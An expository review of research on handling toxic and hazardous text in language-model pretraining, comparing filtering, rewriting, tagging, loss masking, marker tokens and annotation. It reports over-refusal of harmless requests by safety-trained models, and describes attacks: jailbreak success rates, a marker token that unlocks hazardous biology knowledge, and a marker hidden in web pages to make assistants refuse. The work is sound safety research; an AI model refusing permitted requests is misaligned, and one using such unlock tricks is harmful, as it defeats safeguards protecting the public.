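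- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 become dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant politely refuses. The model then turns these dialogues into articles about the moral point.
- Where the original unsafe text remains in the training data, the researchers insert a warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained mainly on educational web pages, code and mathematics. After they were all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, hardly any attacks succeeded against any of them. Differences appeared after further training on school mathematics, which is harmless but weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

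| Pretraining text | Successful attacks (%) | Average of nine general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | Not given |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Plus warning tags | About 8 | Not given |

Strict page filtering made the model slightly easier to attack than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think that a model that never sees unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Adding rewritten pages then lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues lowered it by a further 8.5, moral lessons by 5.1 and tags by about 12. The researchers describe the gain from moral lessons as the largest, but it is the smallest in their own figures. Each step builds on the ones before it, so the gain from each might differ if they were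 added in another order.

Only the first of these additions tests whether a harmful page carries information worth keeping. The dialogues and moral lessons teach the model to refuse, and a developer could write such material without using any harmful pages. The evidence that rewriting preserves factual knowledge is weak. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, were 35.2% with all pages, 34.6% with only the safest pages and 33.0% once the researchers added the rewritten ones. The drop is small, but a method that is supposed to preserve facts should not lower the score.

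The tags work partly during text generation, when a search procedure keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the warning tag is to follow each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and continues with the most probable of the rest. The last drop in the table therefore probably comes partly from this search as well as from training. When the researchers used the tags only in later fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

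### A rewritten leaflet as a historical source

The scoring instructions for *Safety Pretraining* list extremist beliefs under score 4 and require the classifier to assign the highest score that applies. If the history article scores a 4 because of the leaflet, the whole article becomes a dialogue about refusing a request and loses its account of the mill town. If it scores lower, it becomes a lesson for children.

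Maini and colleagues give an example of such a lesson. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings of three Black people in Duluth, Minnesota, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, though the original doesn't mention trees. The opening of this conversation gives no place, date or number of victims and doesn't mention the souvenir trade. A model trained on the rewrite could learn that lynching was wrong and connected with racism, but it would learn less about what happened in Duluth.

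The prompts make this kind of loss more likely. One includes the instruction to "remove or rephrase any harmful, traumatic, or propaganda-like content", and several require every sentence to be safe when read alone. A quotation from a fascist leaflet can't meet that requirement, however carefully a historian introduces it.

Rewriting only the leaflet would save the historian's text but could falsify the source. Suppose the leaflet calls certain families parasites and orders them to leave town by spring. A polite rewrite might invite them to consider moving. Because the historian introduces the leaflet with "the leaflet read", the rewrite would be a false quotation. This is arguably worse than deleting the leaflet, because it teaches the model that the party addressed these families politely.

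The developer could avoid this by replacing the quotation with a report that the leaflet insulted several families and ordered them to leave by spring. The report is accurate and keeps most of what the model needs to follow the rest of the article. However, the rewriter must see the surrounding page and change "the leaflet read" as well. HSPD uses only the statement, and its ranking favours a harmless version in the speaker's own voice. A report also loses the party's words, so a model trained on it would learn what the party demanded but not how to recognise its style.

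By the usual rule of thumb, producing 18 rewritten versions of a text with HSPD's two models takes about three times as much computation per token as training a 7-billion-parameter model on that text. But a developer would rewrite only the flagged text. If that is 1% of the corpus, rewriting adds about 3% to the computation needed for training.

Maini and colleagues generated far more, about 100 billion tokens. Generating that much text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 16% of the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, but less than half a percent of the computation for a 70-billion-parameter model. For a large developer, computation is therefore a weaker objection to rewriting than accuracy, especially as the same rewritten text can be used to train many models.

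### Tagging sentences as good or bad

Marking leaves the original words alone, so it can't falsify them. The method goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues, who called it conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence or line of a document and put a special token in front of it, "good" if the score reached a threshold and "bad" if it didn't. The model trains on all the text and learns what tends to follow each of these two tokens. When using the model, the developer starts it off with "good" and blocks it from producing either token.

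In Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), about 1% of sentences get no token, because a model trained only on tagged text does worse on ordinary text. Maini and colleagues, summarising the results, say that tagging led to lower toxicity than fine-tuning in models of around 100 million parameters.

In the history article, the leaflet's insult would get a "bad" token and the historian's sentences "good" ones. The model could then use the leaflet to predict the town's reaction while learning not to produce text like it. This depends on the classifier. A toxicity classifier would probably pass the demand that the families leave by spring if it is politely worded. The model would then learn the demand as an example of good text, which is worse than no label.

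The tags in *Safety Pretraining* are much less precise. If the classifier flags the whole 1,000-token article as unsafe, the article receives about 50 tags at random positions. On average, only three fall inside the leaflet, and the other 47 mark the local history as unsafe.

### Reading the leaflet without learning to write it

A model trained on tagged text still learns to write the leaflet, and the tag only discourages it from doing so. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG, a method intended to prevent the model from learning this at all. SLUNG keeps risky tokens in the text but changes the loss on them. The simpler version uses ordinary loss masking, while another also penalises the model for predicting toxic tokens.

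Rathi and Radford masked medical text so that models would learn less medicine. Wang and colleagues also mask text, but they hope the model will learn something from the masked words. For example, if a historian quotes a leaflet and the leaflet is masked, the model still has to make sense of the leaflet to predict the historian's next sentence well.

The researchers took OLMo 1B, an open model trained on Dolma, shortly before the end of its pretraining and trained it on 4 billion more tokens. About 212 million of these came from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Dolma's sentence classifier labelled 97 million of those as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. The researchers masked the possibly and definitely toxic tokens, and compared this with training on everything and with deleting all the toxic sentences.

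The researchers measured how well each model understood toxicity by training a simple classifier on its internal states to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Deleting the toxic sentences didn't improve this ability over the original model. Masking them did, and worked better than training on them normally. The masked model also wrote much less toxic text than the one trained on everything. Adding more toxic documents made its output somewhat more toxic, but the increase was far smaller than with normal training.

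This experiment directly compares deletion and masking on the same documents, and masking improved recognition of toxic text more without making the model worse elsewhere. Perplexity on new, harmless Reddit text was 17.14 with masking and 17.19 with deletion. But the model was small, and the toxic text appeared only at the very end of training. The test of understanding was also narrow, since telling toxic comments from harmless ones is much easier than explaining the purpose of a leaflet.

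A second experiment by Wang and colleagues tests understanding more directly. They fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked every author's name. The model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after normal training. It still answered 20.8% of questions completely correctly, compared with 28.2% after normal training and 3.5% before any training. The model had learned facts about people whose names it rarely wrote. Similarly, a model might learn who printed the leaflet and how the town reacted without learning to reproduce the leaflet.

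### Marking hazardous sentences and unlocking them

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) instead teach the model the hazardous material on purpose, but tie it to a marker. They target dangerous biology, which shares most of its vocabulary with medicine.

One method further trains a finished chat model on 5,000 biology papers mixed with encyclopedia text. A special token precedes each sentence whose wording is closer to laboratory manipulation than to clinical medicine, which is about 40% of the sentences. Fine-tuning on questions about hazardous biology then teaches the model to answer correctly when the token precedes the answer, and to refuse a quarter of the same questions when the token is absent. The token is absent in normal use, so the model should refuse.

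The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Method | Hazardous biology, correct (%) | Biology, virology and general knowledge, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Marking | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Refusal training alone blocks more hazardous questions, but it also blocks more harmless ones. A model trained this way refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the model trained on marked papers refused 33. The marking matters as well as the fine-tuning, because a model fine-tuned without the marked papers still answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions.

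Lee and colleagues also varied the share of correct practice answers from 30% to 100%. Models with more knowledge of the hazardous material were better at refusing only hazardous questions (a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). This supports the idea that a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse the right questions about it, and it fits Rathi and Radford's finding that token-filtered models can't easily distinguish one branch of medicine from another. For the leaflet, the same approach might produce a model that explains fascist propaganda but declines to write any, though nobody has tried it on extremist text. Lee and colleagues didn't test a model trained on filtered data either, so they compared marking only with other ways of correcting a finished model.

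### Comments in place of tags

A tag gives the model one bit of information. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) instead inserts a short comment in the voice of the assistant the model will later become. A language model given a written list of values writes each comment in response to the part of the page before it. The comments average 53 tokens.

The researchers pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They added comments to every page that the *Safety Pretraining* classifier scored at 3 or higher and to an equal amount of harmless text. Together, these made up about 10% of pages. For comparison, they trained two models without comments, one on all the pages and a "filtered" one with the loss masked on the whole of each harmful page. Each masked page filled a training example of its own, so masking it had the same effect as discarding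 it.

All the models then received the same training as assistants. The model trained on comments throughout pretraining followed the list of values better than the filtered and unfiltered models, and resisted more attempts to make it comply with harmful requests. In moral dilemmas about AI behaviour, it chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. Filtering brought no such improvement. In a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, the improvement on the dilemmas was only about two points, so the benefit may grow with scale.

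These results favour annotating a harmful page over discarding it, but they have three limitations. The tests measure an assistant's values and refusals, not how toxic its writing is. The later training used answers in the same style as the comments, and much of the gain on the dilemmas depended on that match. The page filter was also poor. Minder and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 975 pages with the worst safety score, and it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and classified 61% as harmless. Many were spam, source code or safety data sheets. A more accurate page filter might have done better in the comparison.

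The same audit points to a practical advantage of marking. When a classifier wrongly flags a page, a page filter loses the page and a rewriter may distort it, but an annotator only adds an unnecessary sentence or two. All the comments added about 0.55% to the training text. A developer who marks text can therefore use a low threshold and catch more of the harmful passages.

One of the smaller experiments complicates Wang and colleagues' idea. Minder and colleagues kept the comments but masked the loss on the harmful pages around them. The resulting model followed the list of values hardly better than one trained without comments. The comments seem to have worked best when the model also learned to predict the text they were about, which loss masking is meant to prevent.

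In the history article, the comment might also fail to address the leaflet, because it is inserted at a random point and its author sees only the text before that point. If every position is equally likely, there is a 40% chance that the comment comes before the leaflet and discusses only the mill town. A developer who has already located the leaflet could place the comment directly after it and include a sentence identifying the leaflet as a party's propaganda and saying whom it threatened. This would also help with the polite demand, which a toxicity score misses, if the model writing the comments recognises the demand.

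### Ignored tags and stolen markers

Filtering leaves less in the model for an attacker to recover than marking does, because marking leaves the knowledge in place and relies on the model to respond to the mark as intended.

Putting Lee and colleagues' marker at the start of the model's answer effectively restores its hazardous knowledge. In a separate test that used the model's normal chat format, this raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 10.1% to 80.4%, slightly above the original model's 79.2%. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep users from writing at that position. Typing the marker into a question doesn't restore the knowledge and makes refusals a little more common. But anyone who downloads the model can put the marker at the start of its answer, and Lee and colleagues accept that their method alone doesn't protect a model released this way.

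A marker can also do damage without unlocking anything. Llama 3.1-8B refused 99.2% of ordinary general-knowledge questions when the marker was added to them. Someone who hid the marker in a web page could perhaps stop an assistant from answering questions about that page. Removing the marker from the vocabulary used to process users' text reduced these refusals to 21.8%, which is still high for harmless questions.

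Later training can override what a model learned from marks. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether or not pretraining had included comments. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The models' values weakened less than their refusals, and the models with comments from the start of pretraining kept their lead.

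The opposite failure is refusing harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in such refusals in their own test. When Minder and colleagues tested the *Safety Pretraining* model on other harmless requests, it refused 33.2%, about twice the rate of their own small models. After they replaced its assistant training with their own, the rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. A student who asks such a model what the leaflet said might get a refusal, even though the developer kept the leaflet in the training text so that the model could answer.

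## The case for leaving toxic text in

The remaining choice is to train on the history article with the leaflet left in, and correct the model afterwards. The argument for this is that a model trained without toxic language can't recognise it, and that developers can correct behaviour better after pretraining than before. For instance, a company that wants a model to moderate a forum needs one that can recognise abuse.

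The case for leaving toxic text in combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The most modest claim is that filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. A related claim is that it reduces the model's general knowledge, because toxic pages also contain facts. The boldest is that filtering makes a model harder to correct, so a model trained on more toxic text can end up writing less of it.

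### Recognising toxicity after page filtering

The claims about recognition and knowledge come from experiments that Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) first released in 2023, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the training text at a time. To vary toxicity, they scored every page in C4 with Perspective and discarded those above a threshold. Their copy of C4 had not been through the usual word blocklist, which they tested as a separate filter. They also tried an inverse filter that discarded the least toxic pages.

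To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and measured how well it distinguished toxic from harmless text in new examples. To test knowledge, they fine-tuned the models on one set of questions and scored them on 27 question-answering datasets. The table gives both results as changes from the unfiltered model, along with toxicity probability (TP).

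| Filter on C4 | Text kept (%) | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering | TP, toxic prompts (%) | TP, non-toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92 | +1.4% | +1.6% | 87.8 | 49.6 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 84.6 | 41.8 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98 | −0.7% | +0.2% | 84.3 | 41.9 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95 | −0.9% | −0.7% | 81.1 | 40.3 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86 | −1.6% | −1.3% | 71.3 | 34.8 |
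| Threshold 0.5 | 76 | −1.8% | −2.1% | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61 | −5.2% | −2.7% | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| C4's word blocklist | 79 | −1.8% | Not given | 74.7 | 31.8 |

Stricter filtering of C4 made the models slightly worse at recognising toxicity. A threshold of 0.5 removes a quarter of the text and lowers recognition by 1.8%, while toxicity probability (TP) on non-toxic prompts falls from 41.8% to 30.0%. Only the strictest filter greatly reduced recognition, mostly on two sets of deliberately difficult examples, where the scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6 (50 is chance). On ToxiGen, a collection of subtly prejudiced statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. When Longpre and colleagues applied the same filter to the Pile, which is more varied, the scores on the difficult examples fell by only 3.4 and 2.8 points. They trained each model only once,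 so part of the large drop on C4 could be chance.

All of these models were trained on some toxic text. The strictest filter still keeps pages that score just under 0.3, and the fine-tuning data included labelled toxic examples. So the results don't test whether a model with no exposure can recognise abuse, but they do suggest that fine-tuning doesn't quite make up for what the filter removed. Longpre and colleagues conclude that pretraining should aim for good recognition of toxic text and leave the reduction of toxic output to later methods.

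### What the discarded pages were worth

The loss of general knowledge was also small, and it varied by subject. At a threshold of 0.5, scores fell by 4.2% on questions based on Wikipedia, 3.3% on biomedical questions and 2.4% on web-based ones, but by only 1.1% on academic questions and 0.3% on common-sense ones.

A smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain why the filtered models did worse, though Longpre and colleagues say it may. In their experiments, every model trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 left 171 billion tokens, so that model repeated only a little of its text.

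A second set of filters, which discarded the pages a classifier rated least like Wikipedia or books, supports the same conclusion. The strictest version removed 54% of C4, yet question answering improved by 0.9% and recognition of toxicity by 1.8%. Toxic output also rose, which the researchers hadn't expected. Which pages a filter removes evidently matters more than how many.

Pages that Perspective rates as highly toxic are on average 2.5 times as long as other C4 pages, and the quality classifier gives them slightly higher scores. Most of the text on them probably isn't abusive. Mendu and colleagues judged pages by whether they promote harm and called only about 2% of C4's pages toxic, whereas the 0.5 threshold removes 24% of the text. The loss in question answering is therefore a better argument against discarding whole pages than against removing toxic passages.

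Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested removing single sentences on a tiny scale. Their 100-million-word corpus included books, subtitles and speech addressed to children, and 3.4% of its sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences made a small model slightly worse at grammar and basic world knowledge. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences made it worse by the same amount, so the toxic sentences helped no more with these skills than any others. Deleting the toxic sentences also reduced the model's preference for stereotypes much more than deleting harmless ones did. The grammar and knowledge tests are too simple to show whether a model has lost knowledge of history, and the researchers didn't test whether it could recognize toxicity.

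### Adding 4chan to C4

The claim about later correction comes mainly from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They argue that each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and a rare concept may share its direction with unrelated, more common ones. If toxicity is such a concept, a developer who pushes the model away from it also pushes the model away from the concepts that share its direction.

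Li and colleagues measure this overlap as the "entanglement" of a concept i:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

Here each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is independent of all the others, and 1 if it is the same as another direction or exactly opposite to it. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added examples of it.

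They then trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each share.

To test whether the models had formed a clearer concept of toxicity, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each of a model's 384 attention heads. Each probe had to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. Probes were more accurate by an average of 0.67 to 1.18 points (95% confidence interval) when the model's training data included 25% 4chan text. The average gain was small, but the number of heads with highly accurate probes grew more noticeably, and those heads are the most useful for correcting a model.

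General ability hardly changed. With equal amounts of training, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The average of eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. These results give very little support to the claim about general knowledge, though 4chan is an unlikely source of facts.

### Toxicity before and after correction

Li and colleagues corrected the models in several ways. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. Another was steering, which shifts activity away from toxicity in the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic text while the model writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

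The table compares models trained with no 4chan text to models trained with 10%. Toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much each correction reduces general ability.

| Correction | ToxiGen prompts, 0% | ToxiGen prompts, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
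| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each type of correction, it was less toxic than the clean model with the same correction. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the scores on RealToxicityPrompts were 29.7, 19.9, 13.0, 13.2 and 16.0 as the share rose from 0% to 20%.

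The steering results look better than they are, because the same strength of steering damages the 4chan model more than the clean one. Strong steering raises the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity. It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85) has a toxicity score of 14.3, slightly worse than the 13.3 of the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88). On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still much less toxic, at 8.2 against 19.8. But the probes' statements also came from ToxiGen, so steering had an advantage on this test if it used those probes. With weak steering, the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests, with almost no increase in loss.

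The DPO result is the most convincing, since toxicity more than halves on RealToxicityPrompts with hardly any difference in loss. But DPO used preference data for helpfulness in general, and it barely changed the clean model. A developer worried about toxicity would use training data that address it directly. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the clean model would do as well with such data.

The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated strings designed to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

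### Later experiments on correction

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but several later experiments bear on the claim. Maini and colleagues' strictly filtered model was easier to attack after further training than their unfiltered one, which fits the claim. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters. They trained one only on pages rated safe. For others, they added rewritten harmful pages and refusals, and in some versions tagged harmful pages, starting at the beginning or after 20% or 60% of training. Before any training as an assistant, the safe-only model was the least safe under ordinary sampling.

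The safe-only model also scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 12.7% for a model that received the extra material from the start. None of the models trained on raw, unmarked toxic text, so the experiment supports treating harmful pages over discarding them, but can't show that a developer should leave them unchanged. The same is true of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones, and presents its results as in line with Li and colleagues'.

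Some evidence goes against leaving toxic text in. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions well despite having seen little medicine, although this may not carry over to toxic text, which mostly lacks the distinctive vocabulary that medicine has. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports that suppressing toxic tokens during training reduced toxicity up to three times as much as DPO and similar corrections.

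Researchers also disagree about what happens when a correction fails. Shao and colleagues argue that later training can't completely suppress what a model learned from toxic text, so the text itself has to change. Li and colleagues accept that corrections bypass toxic behaviour without erasing it, and that even harmless fine-tuning can undo them. They conclude that the model might as well learn about toxicity properly. That is reasonable for a company that keeps control of its model, but if anyone can download and retrain the model, its toxicity score before correction matters more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 10% 4chan text raised that score from 31 to 46 on RealToxicityPrompts.

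### Whole forums and single passages

Leaving the leaflet in the history article is a much smaller step than adding 4chan to C4. The smallest share of 4chan data Li and colleagues added was 5%, while GPT-4o mini marked 0.74% of the lines in a FineWeb sample as offensive. 4chan posts also have a distinctive style and come without a historian's explanation. The models may have learned to recognise the forum as much as toxicity in general, which would make the direction easy to find and steer away from. A leaflet quoted in sober prose might not help in the same way.

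The absolute amounts are closer than the shares. Ten percent of Li and colleagues' training text is about 2 billion tokens. If one in 2,000 documents in Dolma is extremist or hateful, as Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate, and those documents are of average length, they make up about 1.5 billion of its three trillion tokens even after filtering. Large filtered corpora may therefore already contain enough toxic text if the absolute amount matters. But if the share matters, as the reasoning about rare concepts suggests, they contain far too little, and switching off the filter wouldn't bring the share close to 10%.

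Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested span filtering. Longpre and colleagues removed the historian's account along with the leaflet, and Li and colleagues added forum posts that had no such account. A span filter would remove the leaflet but keep the historian's sentences saying that it threatened several families, and neither experiment shows how well a model could learn to recognise threats from those sentences.

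The closest test is Wang and colleagues' experiment with toxic Reddit documents. Masking the toxic sentences, so that the model read them but wasn't trained to predict them, improved recognition more than ordinary training on them did. Deleting them didn't improve recognition. This supports the idea that recognition requires exposure, but it doesn't support training a model to predict the leaflet, since reading it is apparently enough.

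### Labelled toxic text added later

A developer could also filter the pretraining text and then train the model on a smaller set of labelled toxic examples. Longpre and colleagues' recognition tests come close to this. They fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, or 1.28 million examples including repeats, and the models pretrained on text filtered at 0.5 came within 2% of the unfiltered one. Most of a model's ability to recognise toxic text seems to come from these later examples.

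For refusals, the evidence is more mixed. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques at the end of pretraining, equal to about 1% of its earlier training data. A comparison model was trained on ordinary educational web text instead. After identical training as assistants, the two models refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO for general helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 points in the model trained on harmful scenarios and by 32.2 points in the other.

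The benefit largely disappeared when Lu and colleagues followed the harmful scenarios with another 500 million tokens of web text. It also shrank when the same amount of scenario text made up a smaller share of training, from 9.1 points at 1% to about 0.5 at 0.0125%. This is some evidence that share matters more than absolute amount, at least for refusals. The model also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

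Labels can also change what a model learns from toxic examples during fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 toxic Reddit replies. Adding an instruction to be "very mean and disrespectful" before the training examples made the model's later replies less harassing. As with tags in pretraining, the model could associate the abuse with the instruction.

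The labelled examples used to train a model to remove toxicity probably need to come from real people. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compares models trained for this task. Those trained on toxic text written by language models scored up to 0.159 lower than one trained on human-annotated text, which scored 0.481. The artificial insults were too repetitive, and one generator used the same swear word more than 15,000 times. A developer who filters toxic pages out of pretraining has a good reason to store them, because they may be the best source of examples for later training.

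## Whether the text around a cut still teaches what was cut

A developer who cuts the leaflet out of the history article keeps 940 tokens, including some in which a historian discusses the leaflet. A model may therefore still learn part of what the leaflet said, and how much it learns depends partly on the method of cutting. With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict the leaflet's tokens, but it can still use them to predict what follows. Placeholder removal and deletion also remove the tokens from the model's context.

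Suppose the article contains "The leaflet read: Leave town by spring. Three families left." The filter flags "Leave town by spring.", which is five tokens long including the full stop.

| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | The leaflet read: Leave town by spring. Three families left. | The leaflet read: … Three families left. |
| Placeholder removal | The leaflet read: □ □ □ □ □ Three families left. | The leaflet read: … Three families left. |
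| Deletion | The leaflet read: Three families left. | The leaflet read: Three families left. |

With loss masking, the model doesn't learn to write the leaflet's demand, but it learns that three families left after it, and understanding the demand helps it predict this. When a placeholder replaces the demand, the model learns only that three families left after some kind of leaflet. Deletion joins two sentences that were never adjacent, so the model learns that the leaflet announced three families' departure.

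### Corrupting one role at a time

Yuan and colleagues separated the two roles in experiments published in September 2026. They wrote the training loss with two copies of the text, a context stream c that the model reads and a target stream y that it learns to predict:

L = Σ −log p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, both streams are the original text x. The researchers replaced about one token in ten to make a corrupted copy x̃, then used it in one stream, both or neither.

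| Condition | Context stream c | Target stream y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | x | x |
| Corrupted targets only | x | x̃ |
| Corrupted context only | x̃ | x |
| Both corrupted | x̃ | x̃ |

The researchers chose the replacement words in two ways. Random replacement takes any token from the vocabulary. Predictable replacement picks from the tokens that a small language model ranks 10th to 50th most likely to come next, given the preceding text. In the sentence "The printer hid the leaflets in a drawer and slid it shut", a random replacement for "drawer" might be "seventeen", and a predictable one might be "field". Neither method uses the words that follow. Predictable replacements had an average loss of 6.6, compared with 4.0 for the original tokens and 17.4 for random ones.

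The researchers trained GPT-2-large on 9 billion tokens under each condition. They defined damage as the increase in loss on clean held-out text compared with clean training. Random and predictable replacements did similar damage when the wrong words served as both targets and context. Predictable words did less damage than random ones when they served only as targets, but more when they served only as context.

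The same reversal appeared in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and in Qwen3 models after further training. In these tests, the two kinds of replacement differed by 0.06 to 0.09 as targets and by 0.04 to 0.07 as context. With only 3% of tokens replaced, the differences shrank to 0.03 as targets and 0.01 as context.

A further experiment points to the cause. The researchers selected wrong words by how well they fitted the text before them and, separately, the 16 tokens after them. When the wrong word was a target, a better fit with the preceding text always reduced the damage. When it was context, a better fit reduced the damage slightly if the word also fitted the following text, and increased the damage if it didn't. A model can probably learn to disregard "seventeen" because it doesn't fit the preceding text, whereas "field" looks like reliable information even though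 it doesn't fit the later text, where the printer slides it shut.

### Masking and flagging known errors

Yuan and colleagues then gave two methods the exact positions of the predictable replacements. One was loss masking. The other was a reliability flag, a learned signal added to each wrong word as the model reads it, so that later predictions can take the warning into account. The flag leaves every term of the loss in place. The score for each method is the share of the damage it recovers:

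(loss with no remedy − loss with the remedy) / (loss with no remedy − loss after clean training)

| Remedy | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag | 39% | 41% |

Loss masking recovered none of the damage, and it left GPT-2 slightly worse than doing nothing. Masking also removes about a tenth of the tokens the model could have learned to predict, which may partly explain this result. Flags at random positions recovered nothing (−1%), so the benefit of flagging came from identifying which words were wrong.

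### From wrong words to toxic ones

The corruption consisted of wrong words, not toxic ones, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. Someone who masks the leaflet mainly wants to stop the model from writing leaflets, and masking works well for that kind of purpose. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, found it highly effective at keeping a small model from memorising sensitive information. When Wang and colleagues masked the names of invented authors, the model learned to write "he" or "she" instead, although training didn't penalise it for using a name.

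The leaflet also differs from a wrong word in that the historian wrote the next sentence to follow it, so reading it should help the model predict the rest of the article. Deleting the leaflet is closer to the harmful context in the experiments, because it leaves a fluent passage that doesn't fit what comes next. Yuan and colleagues didn't test deletion, because it would have misaligned the two streams.

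Loss masking still leaves the masked tokens in place as context for later ones. Yuan and colleagues cite later work by Kosireddy and Lucas in which a masked token's identity remained in the model's internal states. This is useful if the model should recognise propaganda, but a drawback if it should know nothing about a subject. It may also explain why placeholders removed more medical ability than masking did in Rathi and Radford's work.

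A flag alone wouldn't be enough for the leaflet, because the model would still learn to write it. Also masking the loss on the flagged tokens would act on both roles, but Yuan and colleagues tested the two remedies only separately.

In another experiment, they replaced stretches of 32 tokens with a language model's continuation of the preceding words, after which the human text resumed. The loss on the first human token rose by 9.6 after the model's most predictable writing, but by only 6.4 after random tokens. In full training the generated text still did less total damage than random tokens, because it was much easier to predict. But a model that rewrites the leaflet should be given the sentences before and after it, or the historian's next remark may no longer make sense.

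### What a model learns from fragments

No filter catches every harmful span, so it matters how much a model can learn from the few it misses. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with occasional short passages of French, such as a man remarking "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile". With the right prompts, the model could still produce basic French.

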